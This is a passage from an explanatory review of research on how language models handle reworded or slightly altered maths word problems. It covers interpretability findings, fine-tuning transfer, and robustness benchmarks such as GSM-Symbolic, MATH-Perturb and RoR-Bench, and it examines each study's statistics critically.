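The full model answered more than 99% of the stories and programs correctly, so the restrictions caused the failures. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand stories and code.

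Much of what those components do probably happens before layer 15. Cheng and colleagues found that the numbers in word problems also reach the last position in layers 15 and 16, so this final step may be the same for word problems and symbolic ones. In "John has 5 cookies", the model might first copy the 5 to the position of "cookies" and retrieve it from there later. The restricted version would block that.

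This would fit a reading stage that varies with the wording, followed by a shared calculation. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers used only one story and one program for each operation, and had chosen the layers to suit sums written in symbols. A restricted version with communication in other layers might solve the stories, and its late layers might or might not do the same job.

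### One list, five instructions

Wording can also affect what a model does after it has read the problem. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models to count the word "apple" in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-3B gave three different answers across five versions of the instruction with the same list.

The table shows these answers beside a reading of the model's internal state just before the feed-forward part of layer 26, near the end of the network. To get this reading, Venkatesh converted the state into word probabilities as if it were the model's final state, and took the most likely number.

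| Version of the instruction | Reading before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 |

The instruction affects both the reading and the answer, but the reading doesn't determine the answer. With the original wording, the feed-forward part of layer 26 changes a 10 into a 14, but with the "how many" wording it leaves the 10 unchanged. Venkatesh infers that something earlier in the network triggers the change. The layout of the list also matters, since the model answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples.

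Venkatesh argues that the model has the correct count and that a late layer overwrites it. A simple probe could predict the count very accurately from the model's activity, even in layers where the wrong answer already dominated. But the probe learned from 13 prompts with lists of 3 to 15 words, and longer lists make longer prompts, so it may have detected prompt length rather than a count. Replacing the output of the suspect part of layer 26 with an average from other lists changed the answer from 14 to 11, which is closer but still wrong.

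Five prompts in one small model can't show how common such effects are. But they suggest that wording can also affect what a model does after reading the problem, as do the month questions where Llama-3.1-8B did the addition correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

### Replaying whole solutions

When a model writes out its working, the internal activity behind an answer can span hundreds or thousands of tokens. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) studied whether activity over whole solutions groups problems by topic, such as geometry or probability, or by approach, such as trying all the cases or setting up equations and eliminating variables.

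The researchers used eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 3,800 problems from five collections, ranging from grade-school stories to competition mathematics. Each model first wrote a solution to every problem. They then ran the prompt and the solution through the same model again and recorded its activity only while it processed the working, not the question or the final answer.

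They reduced each recording to a "signature" with three numbers for every recorded module, or component of the network. If h stands for the activity of one unit at one token, the numbers are:

- a, the average of |h| over all the module's units and all the tokens of the working.
- r, the square root of the average of h².
- a × g, where g measures how strongly the model's loss on the working depends on the module's parameters, relative to the size of those parameters.

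For a module with two units and a single token, with activities of 3 and −1, a is 2 and r is √5, or about 2.24. Swapping the two activities would change neither value. The signature records how active each module was but not which of its units were active, so two solutions with the same signature could use different units. It also averages over the whole solution, which removes most information about the order of the steps.

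Goudarzi and colleagues compressed each signature to 20 numbers and grouped the signatures with k-means, which finds a chosen number of centres, k, and assigns each signature to the nearest one. They did this separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection, without giving k-means any information about topics or approaches.

They tried values of k from 5 to 12 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If a solution's average distance is 4 to the others in its own cluster and 5 to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. A score near 1 means the clusters are clearly separated, and one near 0 means they overlap. The average was 0.204, so most of the clusters were not clearly separate.

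The clusters were also coarse. The researchers found 225 of them, averaging 135 solutions each. For the competition problems in the MATH collection, all eight models ended up with five clusters, the smallest number allowed, and even fewer might have scored better. One of those clusters includes problems from algebra, geometry, number theory and precalculus. The solutions in it all turn the conditions into equations, eliminate variables and solve what is left, which would describe much of school mathematics. Two wordings of a slope problem could therefore fall into the same cluster even if the model solved them by quite different steps.

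### What the clusters contain

Goudarzi and colleagues first checked whether the clusters had some structure. In all 40 combinations, the silhouette score was higher than for any of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. This is a weak test, because k-means groups nearby points together and so would beat random groupings even on points spread evenly over a square. A stricter test would have compared the scores with those from running k-means on artificial signatures with no real clusters.

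They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to judge the five solutions closest to the centre of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed a common approach that the judge could describe specifically. "Algebraic manipulation" was too vague, and a label that only repeated the topic didn't count. Claude passed 82% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 passed 77%. For 80 control sets, each with five solutions drawn at random from other clusters, the rates were 6% and 11%.

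The large gap shows that solutions with very similar signatures tend to have similar approaches. It is weaker evidence about whole clusters, because the judges saw only the five most central of about 135 solutions. The controls were also scattered, so they would be less alike than five close neighbours on almost any measure.

Clusters based on the text of the solutions would have been a better control. Goudarzi and colleagues made such clusters from word frequencies, but they report only how well these matched the topics. One topic accounted for more than 70% of the solutions in 82% of the text clusters, compared with 37% of the activity clusters, so activity follows topic less closely than vocabulary does. Because they don't report the judges' verdicts on the text clusters, it is unclear whether activity follows approach more closely than vocabulary does. They also note that no human experts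 checked the judges' labels.

### Rewording the problem or asking for another approach

The researchers' last test bears most directly on wording. They took 50 problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, along with 130 prompts that asked for particular approaches, an average of 2.6 per problem. Each model solved all of these and the originals, and the researchers clustered the new signatures. They report two measures:

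- The shift rate is the share of problems for which the prompts asking for different approaches led to at least two different clusters.
- Paraphrase invariance is the share of paraphrases that stayed in the same cluster as the original.

The shift rate ranged from 60% to 96%. Paraphrase invariance was between 70% and 84% for seven of the models and 48% for Mistral-7B. Goudarzi and colleagues take this as evidence that the clusters follow the approach rather than the wording.

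These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the shift rate is a share of problems while invariance is a share of prompts. A problem counts as shifted if any two of its approach prompts fall in different clusters, so each additional prompt makes a shift more likely. A fair comparison would use the share of problems for which at least one paraphrase changed cluster.

This share isn't reported, but the published figures limit what it can be. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, invariance was 72%, so 28 of the 100 paraphrases moved. If they moved in pairs, they affected only 14 of the 50 problems, or 28%. If each belonged to a different problem, they affected 28 problems, or 56%. The same calculation for the other models gives these ranges:

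| Model | Problems shifted by approach prompts | Paraphrase invariance | Problems with at least one paraphrase that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 72% | 28–56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 84% | 16–32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 78% | 22–44% |
| Ministral-8B | 94% | 82% | 18–36% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 48% | 52–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 68% | 76% | 24–48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 70% | 30–60% |
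| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 78% | 72% | 28–56% |

For seven models, the approach prompts had the larger effect even at the top of the range. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B the difference could be as small as 8 percentage points, and with only 50 problems the shift rate is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The difference is much more convincing for Ministral-8B. In Mistral-7B, rewording may have had as much effect as a change of approach.

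The clusters could partly reflect the layout and vocabulary of the written solutions rather than the method, much as layout affected the correlations between influence scores for slope answers. The signature comes from the model's activity on the solution text. Listing cases produces different text from setting up an equation, while a paraphrased question may well lead to almost the same text as the original. Researchers could test this explanation by having a model write out the same approach in different styles, for example as a numbered list and as continuous prose. The model also may not use the approach it is asked to use.

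The paraphrases only reworded the problems and did not turn a story into a table or an equation, so the test doesn't show whether such a change would move a solution to another cluster. The researchers also did not alter the models' activity, and they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't identify the parts of a model that carry out an approach.

### Single steps within a solution

Studying one step at a time avoids averaging over the whole solution. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided models' written solutions into passages and had GPT-5 label each as one of eight kinds of step. For the tank problem, "3 litres after 2 minutes gives the point (2, 3)" would be a direct mapping from words into mathematics, quoting the slope formula would be recall, and 11 − 3 = 8 would be arithmetic.

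They trained a probe to recognise each kind of step from a model's activity, then tested it on passages it hadn't seen. They also tried to recognise the steps from the words alone. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B. Each is the probability of ranking a passage of the right kind above one of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Average score |
|---|---|
| Position in the solution | 0.718 |
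| Words in the passage | 0.849 |
| Internal activity | 0.937 |

The words alone contain a great deal of information, which is a reason to be cautious about the clusters of whole solutions. But activity contained more in all three models that Jeong and colleagues compared in this way. They also compared passages that had similar words but different kinds of step with passages that had different words but the same kind of step. Activity tended to follow the kind of step rather than the wording for all eight kinds, and the result was statistically clear for five.

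These controls have limits. The word-based methods used only word counts, not word order, so a stronger text-based method might have closed some of the gap. GPT-5's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) proposes comparing whole sequences of steps by looking at how a model's internal state changes from one step to the next. Suppose two numbers describe the state, and it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 2) in one solution and from (5, 5) to (6, 7) in another. The states are far apart, but the change is (1, 2) in both. The paper's hypothesis is that arguments with the same logical structure will follow similarly curved paths even when their topics or languages differ. For the two-point question and the tank story, the states could reflect the topics, geometry and water, while the changes reflect the subtractions and the division.

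### Training on one topic and testing on another

If a model uses one approach across several topics, practising it in one topic should help in another. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* by fine-tuning five base models. Their experiment is close to training a model on two-point questions and testing it on tanks.

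One of their approaches was the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, at least one box must hold two or more). Another was to count the unwanted cases and subtract them from the total. The researchers had geometry and number theory problems for each approach. Llama-3-8B initially solved 0.5% of the geometry pigeonhole problems. It solved 38.8% of them after training on 180 pigeonhole problems in number theory, but only 3.3% after training on 180 geometry problems that used the subtraction approach.

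In the same comparison, training on the same approach did better than training on the same topic for all 40 combinations of model and target. The average advantage was 14.3 percentage points in this experiment and 10.8 in a larger one with probability and combinatorics. Each set of training problems served once as the match in approach and once as the match in topic, so the advantage can't be due just to some sets being better training material. Extra examples on the same topic hardly helped, while extra examples of the same approach kept raising accuracy.

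Problems on the same topic were also more alike in wording, measured both by vocabulary and by a model that compares meanings, so similarity between the questions doesn't explain the gains. But Goudarzi and colleagues compared only the questions, and the models were trained on worked solutions. Two pigeonhole solutions may share phrases and a layout even if one is about triangles and the other about remainders. The models might have learned an approach that works in both topics, or a way of writing solutions that tends to lead to the right answer in both.

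## Tests that change the wording and keep the answer

Researchers need access to a model's parameters to record or copy its internal activity, so most of the evidence so far comes from small open models. Tests that use only a model's answers work with any model, including commercial ones. Researchers reword a problem without changing the answer, then check whether the model still gets it right.

### Average accuracy and solving every version

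The usual score is average accuracy, and the drop is a model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the reworded ones. A stricter score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves it in every wording.

Random slips alone lower this score, as with the three paraphrases in *Beyond Compression*. If each problem comes in five wordings, a model with a 97% chance of answering any question correctly will solve all five versions of only about 86% of the problems (0.97⁵). If it fails the same 3% of problems in every wording, the score stays at 97%. To show an effect of wording, researchers have to compare this score with the score from repeated attempts at a single wording.

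### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It took 100 questions from GSM8K, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in the blanks of each question in 50 ways. Only changing the names keeps the answer the same, since new numbers change the answer but not the steps that lead to it.

Twenty-five models answered the questions, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers had more.

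Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the length of the questions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to find the price of a 60-minute call. A longer version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Another variant, NoOp, adds a remark that should not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

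| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. In this report's terms, the models would be relying on templates.

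### Chance and larger numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, challenged the statistics. Some variation between sets is inevitable. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The observed gaps of 12 and 15 points are smaller, probably because some questions are reliably easy for a model and others reliably hard.

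When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, they found a significant difference between old and new versions for only 4 of the 25. Three did worse on the new versions and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Some of these differences look doubtful, because in the GSM-Symbolic results Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b have the same scores on the new versions as their fine-tuned counterparts, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points or more. This may be a copying error. Across all the models together, there was weak evidence of a decline.

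The new numbers also tended to be larger. One original question is about 62 toys, but its new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three additions and subtractions in this question right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is about three-quarters of the model's actual drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single question.

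On the longest questions, Gemma2-9b-it must often have chosen the wrong steps, because its arithmetic errors were too rare to explain its score. It got only 41.8% of these questions right, although by Apple's count 97.1% of the equations it wrote for them were correct. At that rate, even a solution with ten equations would be free of arithmetic errors about 75% of the time.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a question should get it right every time, whatever names it uses, and that Gemma2-9B fails to do this. This is a fair point about wording, because new names don't make the arithmetic harder. But random slips would produce the same inconsistency, and testing the model repeatedly on the original question would show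 how common such slips are.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new versions had larger numbers overall, and once the researchers allowed for this, the change remained significant for four of the eight.

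They then rewrote the solutions to the eight worked examples in the prompt, in two styles of English and two of Python. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant in any of the new formats. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the change than patterns learned from training data.

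Newer models do much better on the long questions. Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, gets 96.3% on the GSM8K test set, 93.9% with new names and numbers, and 89.4% with two extra clauses. Phi-4-reasoning scores between 90% and 92% on all three versions. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) report these figures in *MathRobust-LV* as a preliminary to their own test.

### Remarks that should make no difference

The statistical criticism does not apply to the drop on NoOp questions, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

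We would expect this from a template that uses every number in the story. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the remark, often didn't help. For the tank problem, a similar test would mention that the tank is 2 metres tall.

Another explanation is that the models assumed the remark was there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun published on LessWrong in March 2026, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's test. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

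One discarded remark says that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which a careful reader might reasonably take into account. But the language model that filtered the remarks may have removed some that mislead language models as well as those that are ambiguous. A second model kept 36% of the remarks, compared with 12% for the first, and the drop was still not significant.

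Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the original mistakes. One of Apple's questions asks what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off today's prices. The rerun suggests that newer models rarely make such mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the older ones interpreted the questions sensibly.

### Changing only the language

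Kirtane and colleagues kept the numbers and changed the story, the phrasing and the letters used for unknowns. They took 130 high-school competition problems, half from the MATH collection and half from a website, and had Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash write four new versions of each. They checked the 520 versions by hand and tested 34 models.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
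|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4% | 48.9% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 79.4% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4% | 72.1% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.4% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | −0.8 |

Scores fell for 28 of the 34 models, most sharply for some of the smallest. Most of the drops are small for a test of this size, since a score of 85% on 130 problems has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5 solved 127 of the 130 originals, and missing one more would have reduced its drop to zero.

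Kirtane and colleagues report only averages, so their results also don't show how GPT-5's mistakes were distributed. It got 16 of the 520 reworded problems wrong. If it failed four problems in all four new wordings, it solved 97% of the problems in every new wording, and those four were probably just hard for it. If it failed 16 different problems in one new wording each, it solved only 88% in every new wording, and either the wording or chance caused the mistakes.

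A reworded problem can also become a different problem by accident. One of the originals is about two dog walkers, Denali with 16 dogs and Nate with 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs as if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. This gives

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x)

and x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4y more first editions as if he gave her y signed copies. The answer key still says 5. But a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition, so read literally, Bob's gift leaves Alice with 16 first editions. The right side of the equation becomes 16/(12 − y), and the answer is 8.

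This flaw may have affected the design of the whole test. In a trial on one problem, apparently this one, o1-mini solved the dog version in all five attempts and the book version in none. It also failed every time on a version with the same flaw, about farmers who grow different crops. Kirtane and colleagues chose complete rewriting for their main test partly because the best models did worst on it in this trial. It is unclear how many of the 520 versions have similar faults.

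Language models often introduce errors when they rewrite test problems. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three earlier methods for automatic rewriting, some of which also change the numbers. Between 5% and 13% of the rewritten GSM8K problems had a wrong reference answer, as did 13% to 20% of those from MATH. Wrong reference answers alone could therefore account for a 10-point drop in a model's score. *RePro* keeps a rewritten problem only if the proof checker Lean confirms its answer. Several models still did worse on these problems than on the originals, so wrong reference answers are not the only cause of such drops.

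### Writing the same quantity in another form

The same volume can be written as 3 litres or 3,000 millilitres, and the same number as 0.5 or 1/2. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 simple word problems and rewrote their quantities as fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units, giving each problem one to three alternative forms. A program calculated the answers exactly, so the answer keys should be reliable.

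| Model | Standard form | Every form | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | Fractions, 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit version | 99.5% | 94.2% | Scientific notation, 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit version | 99.5% | 93.5% | Scientific notation, 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 98.1% | Smaller units, 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | Smaller units, 69.9% |

These losses are larger than random errors would cause. With 2.4 forms per problem on average, a model that got 96.9% right in each form would solve about 93% of the problems in every form if its errors were random, but Mistral solved 84.8%.

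The results first looked far worse because the program that checked the answers was strict. The prompt asked for a number and a unit, and the program accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10^4, which is how the models often wrote large numbers. It marked only 1.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers to the problems in scientific notation as correct. When Atta-Duncan allowed for the usual notation, the figure rose to 98.8%. Across the five models, the share of problems solved in every form rose from 57–79% to 85–98%. Much of Qwen's remaining losses on scientific notation came from answers that hit the length limit. Of the answers the 8-bit version finished, 99.6% were correct.

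Mistral did have trouble with units. Of its 301 errors with smaller units, 265 were wrong by exactly a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. Mistral calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres and then answered "3630 meters". Here the model chose the right operation and carried it out correctly but failed to convert the result, much as Llama-3.1-8B sometimes failed to turn a correct sum into a month.

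Ordinary paraphrases had much less effect. In a smaller experiment, each model answered three versions of a problem. The model's answers differed in 15 of 1,200 cases when only the phrasing changed, and in 122 when the quantities took different forms. Number words caused almost no errors, unlike in the sums written wholly in words, but the experiment used only the words "two" to "twelve".

### Reworded competition problems

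The AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year. In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model paraphrase all the problems from 2026 and another check the paraphrases. The paraphrasing lowered K2-Horizon-375B's score from 90.0% to 86.7%, and the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B's from 80% to 70%.

These drops of 3.3 and 10 points are net losses of one and three problems, and each model may have lost more problems while gaining others. The clearest possible result for the smaller model is three problems lost and none gained. Even then, if each change was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, all three would be losses one time in eight. That is weak evidence of an effect, and a single lost problem is almost no evidence.

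*Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual formula for error bars badly understates the uncertainty on small tests. For a score of 30 out of 30, the formula gives error bars of zero width, but a model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

Leang and colleagues built a system that requires a model's answer to pass a formal proof check and has the model try again if its mathematics was wrong. With this system, both K2-Horizon models solved all 30 problems in both wordings. They could therefore solve the problems they had missed, at least with several attempts and help from other models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved all 30 originals without the system, but the study did not test them on the paraphrases.

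In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) took 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, and renamed the variables in four ways. In one problem, the volume V became "volume" (helpful), "calendar" (unrelated), "surfacearea" (misleading) or "mnbvcxza" (meaningless). Across 18 models, helpful names made almost no difference, and the other three kinds lowered accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers changed the problem and its answer but kept the plan of the proof.

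When a model failed only because of the new names, giving it the beginning of an expert's solution often helped it recover. This suggests that the model had a usable method but went wrong early. The expert's opening may also have clarified what the strange names meant, which would suggest that the model had trouble understanding the problem.

Experts wrote the alternative versions for *MathAdv* (2026), a collection of theorems to prove. Most models proved the original but failed on the equivalent version more often than the reverse. Comparing the counts in both directions helps separate an effect of wording from random slips, though the counts here are small.

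### What a small drop leaves open

A model's score could drop only slightly when the wording changes because it has learned a separate template for each wording and been trained equally on them. The same could explain equal scores on any two wordings. The changes in these tests are also mild, such as replacing dogs with books or x with y.

The reworded problems may also resemble text the model has already seen, which can raise the model's score. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from three standard tests, including GSM8K. The models then scored as well as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, on those tests.

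Filters that look for matching runs of words would miss many such questions. For example, "a tank that fills at a steady rate holds 3 litres after 2 minutes and 11 litres after 6" can be reworded as "water runs into a tank at constant speed; at 2 minutes it contains 3 litres, and at 6 minutes 11 litres". The two versions share no run of three words, so a filter that looks for runs of ten would find no match. Such filters can also flag text wrongly, for instance when two different multiple-choice questions have the same list of options.

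Training data can include reworded questions even when developers don't intend to cheat. Developers use language models to rephrase problems so that they have more training data, as Yu and colleagues did with the GSM8K training questions. Language models also wrote the paraphrases for *MathRobust-LV* and the AIME test, so the tested models may have been trained on text in a similar style.

Contamination can also make a drop larger, if a model has memorised the original question but not the new version. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B lost about 5 points on the problems from MATH and 18 on those from the website, which were not in MATH. If memorisation caused the drops, we might expect the larger one on MATH, because it is a well-known test set. The result doesn't rule out memorisation, though, because the website is public too.

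Wordings that hardly exist in any training text would be more informative. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) takes AIME problems and, for example, writes every second line backwards or defines words to mean their opposites. Hao and colleagues report that leading models largely coped with these changes. The models are unlikely to have learned a separate template for problems with every second line reversed. But a model that writes out its working can first put the lines the right way round, and may then apply a template it learned for the familiar wording.

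## Tests that keep the wording and change the problem

If a model chooses a solution template by recognising familiar words, it should go wrong when a small edit to the problem means the template no longer applies. Researchers test for this by changing as little of a well-known problem as they can while changing its answer. Unlike the irrelevant remarks in GSM-Symbolic, which a model could safely ignore, these edits affect the answer.

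### Which mistakes point to replay

The line through (2, 3) and (6, 11) has slope 2. Three small edits to that question give different answers:

| Edited question | Right answer | Answer that suggests replay | Mistake with another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the slope of the line through (4, 3) and (4, 11)? | It has none | 2 | 0, the slope of a horizontal line |
| How much does x change per unit of y on the original line? | 1/2 | 2 | 4/7, from calculating 11 − 3 as 7 |
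| What is the slope of a line perpendicular to the original? | −1/2 | 2 | 1/2, from forgetting the minus sign |

If a model answers 2, we can't tell whether it replayed a stored answer or the steps of the slope formula. Changing the numbers can distinguish these cases. On the line through (1, 4) and (3, 10), x changes by 1/3 per unit of y, but a model that replays the formula will answer 3, and one that replays the old answer will still answer 2.

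The model may also simply be unable to solve the edited problem. To check, researchers can ask for the same quantity in less familiar words, such as how many minutes the tank takes to gain one litre. If the model correctly answers 1/2 here but answers 2 when the question is about points, the familiar wording probably caused the error.

### Small edits to competition problems

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method. A hard edit changes about as little text, but the new problem needs a more difficult method because the original one no longer works.

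In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. Only 20 of the 720 possible ordered selections meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

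The table shows the percentage of correct answers from each of the 18 models. The last column gives the drop from simple to hard edits in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 12.9 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 | 15.8 |
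| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 43.7 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 22.9 |
| Mathstral-7B | 36.6 | 36.2 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
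| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.6 | 27.6 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| MAmmoTH2-8B | 12.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

MetaMath-13B has the smallest drop only because its score was already low after simple edits. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7% after simple edits. On problems from the test set, it solved 5% before the edits and 8% after. It had apparently memorised solutions to particular training problems, and those solutions did not work even for new numbers.

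For the other models, the drop is weak evidence of replay, because the hard edits were meant to make the problems harder. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at cases where a model failed the hard version but had solved an easier one. They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimate that o1-mini wrongly reused the original assumptions or method in 40% of its errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%.

If those shares hold for all such errors, replay caused o1-mini to miss about 22 problems, or 8 points of its 16.5-point drop, and Claude to miss about 29, or 10 points of its 19.7-point drop. But 20 errors is a very small sample, so o1-mini's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

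The models seldom repeated the original answer. o1-mini did so in 9 of its 60 errors on hard edits, and for 15 of the 18 models the share was below 10%. A model wrote out the same response to both versions only once. The models mostly replayed an assumption or a technique, and sometimes only on some attempts. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude the seating problem 20 times, it answered correctly half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes came from replay.

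Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. o1-mini then solved 24 hard versions it had failed before, and failed 24 it had solved. They attribute the new failures to the misleading example. Some of these failures would probably have occurred anyway, since the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### Two cars that never meet

Edits that make a problem easier avoid the objection that the new version is harder. An early example is *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), which turned problems about people working together into problems about people walking together. Six people make twice as much as three but walk no further. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%, and in 52.8% of the errors on the new problems, the models still used the number of people in the calculation.

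*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, RoR-Bench, with 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs with images. In one text problem, two cars start 300 km apart, drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet. Each edited problem had to require a different idea to solve, so annotators could not just change the numbers.

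Scores on the text problems fell by an average of 52 points:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, with a note that the problem is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
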